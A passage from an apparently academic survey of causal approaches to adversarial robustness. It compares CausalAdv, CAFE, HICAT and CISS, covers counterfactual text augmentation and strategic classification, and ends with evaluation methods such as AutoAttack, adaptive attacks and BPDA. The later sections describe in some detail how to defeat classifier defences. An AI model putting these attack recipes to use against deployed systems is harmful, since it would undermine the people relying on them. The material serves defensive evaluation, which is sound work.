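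CausalAdv also reduced overfitting. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD had dropped to 46.38% for the plain network but was 51.82% for CausalAdv, so the gain depends partly on when training stops. An attack that also targeted the new loss terms lowered CausalAdv's accuracy only to 51.68%, but running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%.

### Two conflicting sets of results

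CausalAdv performed much worse in a competitor's tests. Another group led by a Zhang, which developed CausalDiff, reports that two CausalAdv variants kept 8.76% and 24.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. CausalAdv's developers had reported 51.56% for the version based on Mądry and colleagues' training and 54.09% for the one based on TRADES.

The low figures are hard to accept as a measure of the method. CausalAdv includes adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack on RobustBench without any causal terms. A result of 8.76% means either that the causal terms greatly reduced robustness or that something went wrong in training or testing. The high figures are not independent either, since CausalAdv's developers measured them. To settle the question, someone without a stake in either method would need to attack the original trained networks.

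DICE, another defence based on causal learning, scores 37.51% in the same comparison. This is also below the RobustBench figure for plain adversarial training, but it is again a competitor's measurement, so it is weak evidence that DICE does worse.

CausalDiff also objects to the approach itself, arguing that a defence built around a model of one kind of attack will be less robust to other kinds. CausalAdv is open to this objection because it learns from perturbations within one fixed budget, as adversarial training does.

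### The attack itself as the instrument

CAFE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, uses the attack as its instrument. It has four steps:

1. Attack an adversarially trained network and record how the features in its last convolutional layer change.
2. Train a small network to turn this change into corrected features that lead to the right label. A second small network competes with it by producing the most harmful changes it can.
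3. Search for a small change to the pixels that produces nearly the same output as the corrected features.
4. Train the final network adversarially, with an extra term that pulls its output on attacked pictures towards the output for the corrected features.

The instrument is the change recorded in step 1. Kim and colleagues discuss the conditions an instrument must meet, but their evidence supports only one of them well, namely that the change influences the attacked features (correlations of 0.7 to 0.9).

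It is doubtful that the change in features caused by an adversarial perturbation is independent of the confounders. Kim and colleagues argue for independence on the grounds that adversarially trained networks keep some accuracy under attack, but this doesn't establish it. As CausalAdv's diagram shows, the perturbation depends on the image, so the change in features can depend on anything in the image, including the background.

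They also need to show that the change has no direct link to the label. To show this, they fed the change alone into the network's final layers and got an accuracy of 0.0%. But a signal with no information about the label would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The 0.0% result is instead evidence of a direct link, because it means the change reliably points away from the correct class, as one would expect from an attack.

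CAFE improved robustness in all the published comparisons. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 to 46.2%, compared with 43.0% for plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The gain over TRADES was only 0.6 points, from 46.1% to 46.7%, and the gains over three other improved forms of adversarial training were between 0.7 and 1.1 points.

This pattern suggests an explanation that does not depend on instruments. The small network in step 2 learns from the correct labels, so its corrected features give the final network a good target for its output on attacked pictures. TRADES already uses a similar target, the output on the unaltered picture, which would explain why CAFE adds less to it.

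### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that mislead

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, question whether a classifier should ignore the background. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 ImageNet pictures per class, accuracy fell for many classes but hardly changed or rose for others. They conclude that the background supports recognition in some classes and confounds it in others.

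A drop in accuracy doesn't show that a background is a reliable clue, though. In the cow-and-gull collection, removing the grass would also make cows harder to classify, because of the confounder.

Their method, HICAT, builds on inverse adversarial examples. These are pictures with a small perturbation that makes the network *more* confident in the correct class, and the network's output on them serves as a target for its output on attacked pictures. Luo and colleagues found that such perturbations shift the network's attention from the object to the background. HICAT therefore subtracts some of the background's contribution:

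corrected target = (scores for the whole picture) − w · (scores for the background alone)

If the whole picture gets a score of 8 for "cow" and the background alone gets 3, the target is 5 for w = 1 and 8 for w = 0. The weight is w = (1 − b)/2, where b is meant to show whether the background helps. To compute b, a separate network classifies the picture twice, once as it is and once with noise in place of the object. If p and p′ are the probabilities of the correct class with and without the object, the published formula simplifies to:

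b = (p − p′) / ( |p − p′| + ξ )

where ξ is there to prevent division by zero. If ξ is tiny, b is almost always close to +1 or −1, whatever the size of the difference. Suppose a cow on grass gets a probability of 0.90 and the grass alone gets 0.85. Then b is close to +1, and HICAT treats the grass as helpful and subtracts almost nothing, although the grass alone is nearly enough for the answer "cow". The score is negative only if the network is more confident without the cow. During adversarial training, another network predicts b from the picture, and it may give intermediate values when it is unsure.

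HICAT also depends on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to locate the object. It applies Grad-CAM to this network to produce a heat map of the regions that most influence the network's output. Moayeri and colleagues showed that such networks can rely on backgrounds. If this one relies on the grass in an image, HICAT treats the grass as part of the object.

Under AutoAttack, HICAT kept 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.85% on ImageNet. These scores are 1.46 and 1.15 points higher than those of DHAT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which always subtracts the background in full. On CIFAR-10, using a fixed weight for all pictures gave 52.99%, one per class gave 53.73%, and one per picture gave 54.56%. Adapting the weight seems to help a little, even if b doesn't measure what its name suggests.

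The next table compares gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for the same wide network, WRN-34-10. Each method's developers reported the figures in its row.

| Starting point | Method added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' training | CausalAdv | 49.58% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | CausalAdv | 52.46% | 54.09% |
| Mądry and colleagues' training | CAFE | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| TRADES | CAFE | 49.0% | 50.1% |
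| DHAT | HICAT (replaces DHAT) | 54.48% | 56.20% |

The two groups that used Mądry and colleagues' training, with the same architecture and the same attack, got baselines about four points apart, a difference at least as large as any gain in the table. Each gain is still meaningful within its own row, where the training conditions were similar, but the final figures can't be used to rank the methods. These figures are also all far below the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, which uses a lot of extra training data.

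### Whether a person can recognise what remains

A method can suppress unstable features and still leave ones that nobody can name. The clearest evidence is a toy dataset by Tang and colleagues. Each picture shows a triangle, a square or a circle with small blocks of colour. In triangle pictures, each block has an 80% chance of being blue, and the other shapes have their own usual colours. PGD attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a CiiV network altered the shapes.

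The result is easy to understand, but the dataset matches CiiV's assumptions by design, because its misleading features are small and local while its causal feature is large. The attacker's budget was also 128/255, sixteen times the usual size. A similar test with a large coloured background would be harder for CiiV, and real backgrounds are often larger than the object.

Tang and colleagues also show that perturbations against CiiV on real photographs follow the structure of the object, while those against an ordinary network look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues found that training with random noise alone can make a network's gradients look meaningful, so the noise CiiV adds could explain the structured perturbations even without its causal loss.

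Kim and colleagues generated pictures to show what different sets of features represent. Pictures from the attacked features resembled the wrong class, and those from the corrected features were recognisable versions of the right one. With the most harmful changes, a fence became something like a hen in the picture. But step 2 of CAFE trains the corrected features to give the right label, so some resemblance to the right class is expected. The pictures also don't show which part of the object the final network uses.

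CausalAdv divides its features into content and style by their directions in the network's last layer, without naming the features in either part. HICAT at least separates regions that a person can point to. An outsider could check its masks against hand-drawn outlines of the objects, then replace the backgrounds to test whether those HICAT counted as helpful were reliable.

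## Text, program code and tables

An image classifier needs detectors to find named features, and an attacker can fool those detectors. Text, program code and tables already consist of named things, such as words, variables or an applicant's income. A classifier can read the word "horror" without a fragile detector, although it still needs one for anything that depends on several words together, such as sarcasm. Attackers cannot change a word by a small numerical amount, such as 8/255, as they can a pixel value, so they replace words, rename variables or alter table entries. Researchers have to specify which of these changes leave the correct label unchanged.

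### Editing a review until its label changes

Film reviews contain many words that predict the reviewer's opinion without expressing it. In IMDb, a standard collection of reviews labelled positive or negative, "horror" tends to go with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) broke such links by paying people to edit reviews so that the opposite label applied. The editors had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The classifier then trains on both the original and edited reviews.

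Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 reviews, 80 negative and 20 positive. The editors add a version of each review that keeps the word but has the opposite label, which gives 80 more positive reviews and 20 more negative ones. The word now occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

The dataset has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version, and 1,707 of these pairs are for training. Kaushik and colleagues also edited pairs of sentences from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *PairCFR* (2024), which proposes a method for training on such data, reports 2,266 original sentence pairs with four edited versions each. The table gives accuracy on film reviews for a linear classifier and for BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

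| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. Training on both versions largely fixed this, and accuracy on original reviews was less than two percentage points below that of training on the same number of reviews, all original. BERT had less to gain because it already relied less on such words.

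Part of the gain may come from models learning the editors' habits, since the same pool of people edited the training and test reviews. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals in 77.3% of cases, so the edits leave traces. Texts from other sources, such as Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, are a better test. On these, training on both original and edited reviews beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

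The results for sentence pairs are worse. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that models trained on the edited SNLI data generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data. The edits could also make models less robust on examples designed to be difficult. The researchers concluded that standard crowdsourced editing is not an effective way to collect training data for language understanding.

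One possible reason, based on the arithmetic for "horror", is that every word the editors leave in place loses its link to the label, whether or not the link was spurious. If a reviewer calls the plot "slow" and the editor changes only the verdict at the end, the classifier learns to ignore "slow", even though it expresses an opinion. Editors who must change as little as possible will leave many such words. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate looser, larger edits instead. These edits improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings they worked better than human edits.

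None of these results measures resistance to a deliberate attack. The classifier should change its prediction when an editor changes the meaning of a review, but an attacker keeps the meaning and searches for any wording that the classifier misclassifies. That wording may have nothing to do with the words that editing neutralised.

### A guarantee against replaced words

A word substitution attack replaces words with others of similar meaning, chosen from a table that lists the permitted replacements for each word. If 40 words in a review have five replacements each, the review has 6⁴⁰ possible versions, or about 10³¹, which is too many to test.

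Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, propose a defence called CISS that can rule out success for every version at once. They start from a confounder. Professional reviewers use more jargon and also give harsher verdicts, so jargon predicts a negative label, and an attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a positive review. The remedy from causal inference is to average over the confounder n as it occurs in the whole population:

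p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) · p(n) dn

For example, suppose the wording of a review implies a 50% chance of a positive verdict if a professional wrote it and 90% if an amateur did. The review contains jargon, and professionals write 80% of reviews with jargon, so the ordinary prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%. The adjustment replaces the 80% with the share of professionals among all reviewers, which removes the information the jargon gives about the author. If that share is 20%, the adjusted prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%.

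The confounder is who wrote a review. CISS has no data on this, so it uses random noise in its place. An encoder turns the review into a list of numbers, and CISS applies randomised smoothing by making noisy copies of that list, which BERT then classifies.

CISS uses interval bound propagation to bound how far any permitted combination of replacements can move the encoder's output. The guarantee holds if this bound is smaller than the distance the smoothed classifier can tolerate, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Suppose the output has two numbers, which the replacements can change by at most 0.9 and 1.2. The output can then move by at most √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5. With σ = 1 and p = 95%, the classifier tolerates a distance of 1.64, so no permitted combination of replacements in this review can change the answer.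 Training adds a penalty whenever the bound comes too close to the tolerated distance.

Interval bounds get looser with every layer and are useless for a network as deep as BERT. CISS needs them only for its shallow encoder, so it can give guarantees for a classifier that includes BERT. The table shows the share of reviews with a correct and guaranteed answer, and the accuracy under ASCC, a substitution attack.

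| Method | Yelp, guaranteed | IMDb, guaranteed | Yelp, under attack | IMDb, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | – | 50.09% | 5.68% |
| Interval bounds on a small network | 83.81% | 68.60% | 84.45% | 74.80% |
| Smoothing with random word replacements | 80.63% | 69.20% | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 76.45% | 91.72% | 78.29% |

A better attack limited to the same table can't push accuracy below the guaranteed figure, except for a small statistical risk that arises because CISS estimates p from 30,000 noisy copies. The confidence for each review is at least 99.9%. Most of the image defences described earlier have no such guarantee.

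The guarantee covers any number of replacements in one review, but only those in the table. It doesn't cover misspellings, added sentences or a new sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues tested CISS against paraphrasing and against inserted and deleted words, each combined with substitutions, and accuracy was between 74.3% and 83.1%. Stronger attacks of these kinds could lower those figures. The table, which lists words that a program judged similar, can also be wrong. If a replacement reverses the meaning of a particular sentence, CISS guarantees an answer that is no longer correct.

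The guarantee holds for any encoder whose output changes little enough, whatever the noise represents, so it doesn't depend on the causal explanation either. CISS draws its noise independently of the label, whereas a confounder is by definition linked to the label, so the noise doesn't literally represent the reviewer's profession. The method doesn't check whether BERT still relies on jargon.

### Names in program code

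In code classifiers, the names of variables and functions are an obvious candidate for a spurious feature. If a program copies text of any length into a fixed-size block of memory, an attacker can exploit it whether the programmer called that block "buffer" or "x". But a network may learn that certain names are common in vulnerable code. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) notes that renaming a single variable or function can make a model's output completely irrelevant to the program.

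*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) treats names as spurious for this reason. Its method, CausalVul, first alters programs in several ways to find which spurious features a model uses. It then applies a causal adjustment on top of the existing model, which avoids retraining a large network. In the paper's experiments, CausalVul improved accuracy, robustness and performance on unfamiliar code for every model tested.

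*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalCode, a framework intended for any model and any task. It generates altered training programs that break the link between spurious features and the model's prediction. An extra term in the loss favours internal representations that stay the same across these alterations. Ye and colleagues applied CausalCode to two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on four tasks: finding defects, sorting programs by what they do, translating code and repairing code. They report that it made both models more robust than the best earlier methods did. This comparison doesn't show how often attacks still succeed, which depends on the task and on the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

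Renaming attacks have a simpler remedy that has no equivalent for photographs. Consistent renaming doesn't affect what a program does, so a developer can replace all its names with neutral ones, such as v1 and v2, before passing it to the classifier. If the replacement depends only on the program's structure, a renaming attack can't change the classifier's output. However, neutral names discard useful information. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* points out that names often reflect what the code does, and its method tries to remove only their misleading influence. Neutral names also don't protect against an attacker who inserts code that never runs or rewrites a loop in another form.

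### Tables of measurements

In a table, every column has a name, and an expert may know which columns influence which. Deep CAMA, the generative classifier with a separate variable for manipulations, has a version for such data. Zhang and colleagues sort the columns by their relation to the label y into its causes (a), its effects (x) and the other causes of those effects (c). Leaving aside the hidden variables, the model computes:

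p(y | a, x, c) = p(y | a) · p(x | y, c) / Σ over all labels y′ of [ p(y′ | a) · p(x | y′, c) ]

The share of cases with each value of c does not appear in this formula, because it is the same for every label and cancels out.

Suppose an illness raises the pulse by 20 beats per minute and recent exercise raises it by c beats, so that x = 60 + 20y + c plus some noise. If a patient has a pulse of 90 and exercise accounts for 10 beats, the other 20 beats above 60 are evidence of the illness. If the same patient had exercised harder, c might be 40 and the pulse 120, which still leaves 20 beats unexplained. So p(x | y, c) is the same in both cases for each label, and the predicted probability of illness does not change. A classifier that had learned from rested patients to associate a fast pulse with illness would wrongly be more confident in the second case.

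This argument favours deep CAMA less than it may seem to. An ordinary network that receives a, x and c estimates p(y | a, x, c) directly, and if it learned this distribution perfectly, an intervention on c would not mislead it either. The two models differ when c takes values that were rare or absent in training. Modelling how the effects arise can help in those cases, but only if the learned p(x | y, c) is still accurate for those values.

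Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data, since they knew of no real dataset with a known causal diagram. As they shifted c further, the ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply, while deep CAMA's changed little. Deep CAMA was also more robust when they shifted the effects directly, as might happen if one hospital's patients rate their pain higher than another's. It did better under adversarial attacks on x and c too. But the artificial data followed the diagram deep CAMA assumes, which is the most favourable case.

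They also gave the model a wrong diagram by listing some effects of the label as outside influences. In the example, suppose the illness causes sweating in 80% of patients, while 20% of healthy people sweat. If the pulse leaves the two labels equally likely, sweating should raise the probability of illness to 80%. A model that treats sweating as an outside influence on the pulse keeps the probability at 50%, because its formula has no term for how the illness affects sweating. In the experiment, such errors reduced accuracy, and deep CAMA was more robust than the ordinary network only when the diagram was not too wrong.

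### When applicants respond to the classifier

The attacks on deep CAMA did not change the label's causes, because changing a cause can change the correct label. People do change such causes when a classifier makes decisions about them, which researchers call strategic classification. For example, the loan applicants described earlier could pay off debts. In this setting, a "causal feature" is a cause of the label, whereas in most image tasks it is an effect of the label.

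Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − cost(a; x)

where f is the classifier's score. They then compare the average true label before and after people respond. If it rises, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For instance, an employer might reward contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions change the score but not the skill.

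Miller and colleagues show by example that a classifier can encourage improvement without using causal features. For instance, study might cause skill, skill might cause a test score, and an employer might look only at the test score. Applicants can study or practise test tricks, and doing both may take less effort than doing each separately. With one cost function that fits their formula, the best response is to raise study by 0.75 and the test score directly by 1.25. Skill then rises by 0.75, although the classifier uses only the test score, which is an effect of skill. If neither activity makes the other easier, applicants only practise tricks and their skill stays the same.

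An employer therefore needs to know both the costs and what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that a general procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also determine the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram. Observational data usually can't settle those directions, so such a procedure needs causal knowledge from another source. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) later proposed a learning algorithm for settings where the changes people make affect their true outcomes.

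Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, ask when a classifier restricted to causes is the best choice. In their example, income affects whether a borrower repays, while education predicts repayment only because social background influences both. Their main theorem is that a classifier using only causes can reach zero error after people respond to it, provided that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and that people are able to move out of that range.

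Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus hidden family support is at least 50, and support is either 0 or 10. Anyone with an income of 50 or more repays, nobody below 40 does, and between 40 and 50 the outcome depends on the support. The bank approves only incomes of at least 50. If a loan is worth enough for people to raise their income by up to 12, everyone from 38 upwards reaches 50 and repays. Everyone below 38 would have defaulted, so every decision is correct. If people will raise it by only 5, those between 40 and 45 keep their current income, and the bank wrongly refuses the ones with family support. If the bank also rewarded education, some applicants might get a certificate instead, which would not help them repay.

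The theorem assumes that income and support together determine the outcome exactly. When chance also affects it, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result. The loss of the best classifier that uses only causes stays below a fixed limit however people respond, and no such limit exists for one that also uses spurious features. But the classifier that uses only causes ignores useful information, so it isn't always the better one. In their simulations, the best classifier gave less weight to the spurious feature as people became willing to put more resources into changing their features, and eventually gave it none.

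Stricter rules can also benefit applicants. Fewer people get approved, which hurts applicants in the short term, but fewer take on loans they can't repay. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an applicant. When the bank starts to anticipate how people respond to its rule, 20% of applicants raise their income instead of gaming the rule. The bank refuses another 10% who would have defaulted and 5% who would have repaid, and applicants spend 0.9 more on average. By the formula of Góis and colleagues, applicants are better off on average if a default costs them more than (0.9 + 10 × 0.15) / 0.30 = 8.

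These applicants change their own circumstances, openly and sometimes by a lot, and are limited by the money and effort this takes. An attacker who alters pixels leaves the correct label unchanged and must stay within the perturbation budget. The applicants want a favourable decision whether or not it is correct, while the attacker needs an error. A lender who relies on causal features can therefore turn some of the applicants' changes into correct approvals, but an altered photograph of a cow still shows a cow, whatever features the classifier uses. The lender loses this advantage if applicants can falsify their records, as in the earlier example.

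## Testing whether the model uses the features and resists attack

The claim that a classifier withstands attacks because it relies on hooves and muzzles needs separate tests of whether it uses those features and whether it is hard to fool, because either can be true without the other. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks but can still depend on backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues found, and a classifier that does use hooves will fail under attack if its hoof detector is easy to fool.

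### Editing the picture

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a feature is to change that feature in the picture, leave the rest alone and compare the outputs. In the cow-and-gull example, an image editor can produce all four combinations of animal and background. The table gives invented scores for a classifier that answers "cow" when the score is above zero.

| | Grass | Sand |
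|---|---|---|
| Cow | 6 | 2 |
| Gull | −1 | −5 |

The classifier is right in all four cases, so its accuracy on swapped backgrounds is perfect, but its scores show that it uses the background. Replacing the cow with a gull lowers the score by 7, and replacing the grass with sand lowers it by 4, more than half as much. An attacker can cut the cow's lead from 6 to 2 just by reversing the network's internal signal for grass. Converting the scores to probabilities would partly hide this drop, because if the scores are log-odds, 6 and 2 correspond to 99.8% and 88%.

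Editing also leaves traces, such as hard edges around a pasted animal, and the classifier may respond to them. ImageNet-9 controls for this by replacing the background in both conditions. The edges are then present in both, so a difference in accuracy must come from what the background shows.

To test whether a classifier uses hooves to recognise cows, the tester can remove them from an image. Covering them with a black box adds a new feature that could itself change the output, so it is better to fill the area with plausible ground and, as a control, to fill an equally large area elsewhere. If the output doesn't change, the classifier may still use hooves, because a muzzle alone may be enough for the answer "cow". The tester should therefore remove the features one at a time and then together, and also add hooves to an image of a gull. Changes to irrelevant content, such as the colour of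 the coat or the brightness of the scene, should hardly affect the output. If the developer trained the model on images with swapped backgrounds, the tester should also make other kinds of edits, because the model may have learned to ignore only background changes.

Concept bottleneck models allow a more detailed check, because each edit should change only one concept score. If removing the hooves also lowers the muzzle score, the muzzle detector partly relies on hooves. To look for leakage, the tester can collect pairs of pictures that have different backgrounds but whose concept scores round to the same values. If the model labels the two pictures in a pair differently, the exact scores carry information that the rounded scores don't.

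### Why a heat map does not settle it

Many papers support claims about which features a classifier uses with a heat map that highlights the animal. Such a map usually shows where small changes affect the output, but the classifier can also rely on features the map doesn't highlight. Suppose the score for "cow" is the larger of two internal signals, 0.9 for hooves and 0.8 for grass. A small change to the grass signal doesn't affect the score, so a gradient map highlights only the hooves. But removing the hooves lowers the score only to 0.8, and a gull on the same grass would also score 0.8 for "cow".

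A saliency map also shows which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature in that part the model uses. A cow's outline and the fine texture of its coat lie in the same place, but only the outline is large compared with the perturbation an attacker is allowed. Finally, some methods train the map directly. The neural harmonizer, for example, trains a network's gradients to match human importance maps more closely. A human-looking map from a harmonized network therefore shows that the training worked, but finding out which features the network uses takes a separate test.

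The location of a successful perturbation is somewhat better evidence, because the perturbation did change the answer. Linsley and colleagues found that attacks affected the surroundings at least as much as the object in every network, including the adversarially trained ones, except the harmonized networks. But location can't distinguish an attack on the object's outline from one on its texture.

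### AutoAttack as the minimum

Before running an attack, the tester has to specify the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the norm and budget for perturbations, and how many attempts count if the model is random. Sinha and colleagues showed that an attack on a classifier that reports named concepts can change the concepts without changing the label, which is a separate threat.

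Robustness tests usually start with AutoAttack, which is designed to work without being tuned for each new defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
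- The second uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, and gets 5,000 tries per picture.

The second attack exists because the usual classification loss can stop working. If the scores for the classes are very far apart, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and PGD stays where it is. Croce and Hein's loss for a target class t avoids this:

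loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y and z_t are the scores of the correct class and the target, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. If the scores are 10, 7, 4 and 2, with 10 for the correct class and 7 for the target, the loss is −3/7, or about −0.43. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss. One CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still classified 79.67% of the pictures correctly after the search with the usual loss, but 41.16% after the search with the new loss.

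Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack is intended as a minimal test, and more testing is needed here because it attacks the final label rather than individual concepts. The new loss it introduces also needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on a detector whose only outputs are "hooves" and "no hooves". For such a detector, the tester can attack the raw score instead. For models on RobustBench, the tester should also check the best known robust accuracy, which the leaderboard lists next to the AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

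AutoAttack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. One defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the classifier's output jumps when the picture changes slightly. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB did not fool the classifier on any picture, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. An attack designed for this defence reduced it much further.

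### An attack built for the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe that attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Because the output jumps, the gradient at a single point is of little use. They made 20,000 small random changes to the picture, used these to estimate how the output changes on average, and ran PGD with that estimate. This lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

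"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" circumvented all thirteen of the defences it selected from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had tested adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, but those attacks were too weak. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the new results. The table gives some examples, and the perturbation budgets differ between rows.

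| Idea behind the defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest activations | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks that vote like an error-correcting code | 57% | 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Average over random blends with other pictures | 57% | 43.9% |

Some of these attacks needed no new idea. For the networks trained to differ, Tramèr and colleagues made the PGD steps three times as large, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking more steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture reduced it to 7%. A different attack then fooled the networks on the remaining pictures.

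One of the thirteen defences is a generative classifier based on variational autoencoders, like deep CAMA. It computes four loss terms for each class, combines them into a score, and rejects pictures whose scores look unusual. The developers had attacked all its parts at once and failed even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the score, so they attacked that one. To avoid rejection, they searched for a perturbed picture whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% at a perturbation size of 8/255. This shows that a complicated generative classifier can look robust because the attack is badly designed, though it doesn't show that every generative classifier is fragile.

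Their advice can be turned into a procedure for the defences described earlier:

1. List every operation between the pixels and the label, including purification, rounding and any search for hidden codes.
2. Attack the parts separately. If the concept detectors fail on their own, a sound final rule won't save the label.
3. Replace operations that block gradients. A rounded concept score becomes the unrounded one, and a majority vote becomes an average of probabilities.
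4. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
5. Attack the whole model with different step sizes, more steps and repeated attempts until accuracy stops falling. Then try an attack that needs no gradients.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong with named concepts. In the earlier example, the cow leads the gull by 3a + 2b − 4c, where a, b and c are the scores for hooves, a muzzle and feathers. For the photograph with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the lead is 3.9. One perturbation lowers hooves by 0.4 and the muzzle by 0.8 and raises feathers by 0.1. The total change is 1.3, and the cow stays ahead by 0.7. Another lowers hooves by 0.5 and raises feathers by 0.7. The total change is only 1.2, but the gull moves ahead by 0.4. An attack that maximises the total change selects the first perturbation, so a tester who uses the total as the loss will conclude that the model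 withstood the attack, even though the second perturbation would have succeeded.

If an attacker can't compute a useful gradient for a step, or the computation needs too much memory, they can run the real step forwards and treat it as returning its input unchanged when computing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues regard this trick, known as BPDA, as a last resort.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced the robust diffusion classifier, which purifies each picture in five gradient steps. Its main result, 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, relies on BPDA, which ignores the gradient of each purification step. To justify this, the researchers compared BPDA with exact gradients, but memory limits restricted the comparison to a version with one purification step. Robust accuracy was 69.92% with BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients, a difference of two pictures out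 of 512. This suggests that BPDA works well enough for one step, but its error can build up over five, so the comparison doesn't settle whether 75.67% is accurate.

They also tried matching the scores of ordinary pictures from other classes, the method that worked for Tramèr and colleagues. The model still classified 90.04% of the attacked pictures correctly, slightly more than its clean accuracy of 89.85%. This is evidence that the attack was weak, and it shouldn't count as a test that the defence passed.

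### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that cause this by design. Some contain a step without a correct gradient, such as rounding concept scores. Others, such as CiiV, add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a third group repeatedly feeds the output of one network pass into the next, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. Multi-step purification carries this risk.

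Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that researchers use to detect masking:

- An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the network does more damage than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random changes turn up adversarial examples.
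- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each of these suggests that the gradient-based search is failing. An attacker who knows the network can always ignore that knowledge, so full access should never make an attack weaker. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a picture of a cow with one of a gull, so the attack should always succeed. The voting networks in the table above, for example, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on ten equally common classes.

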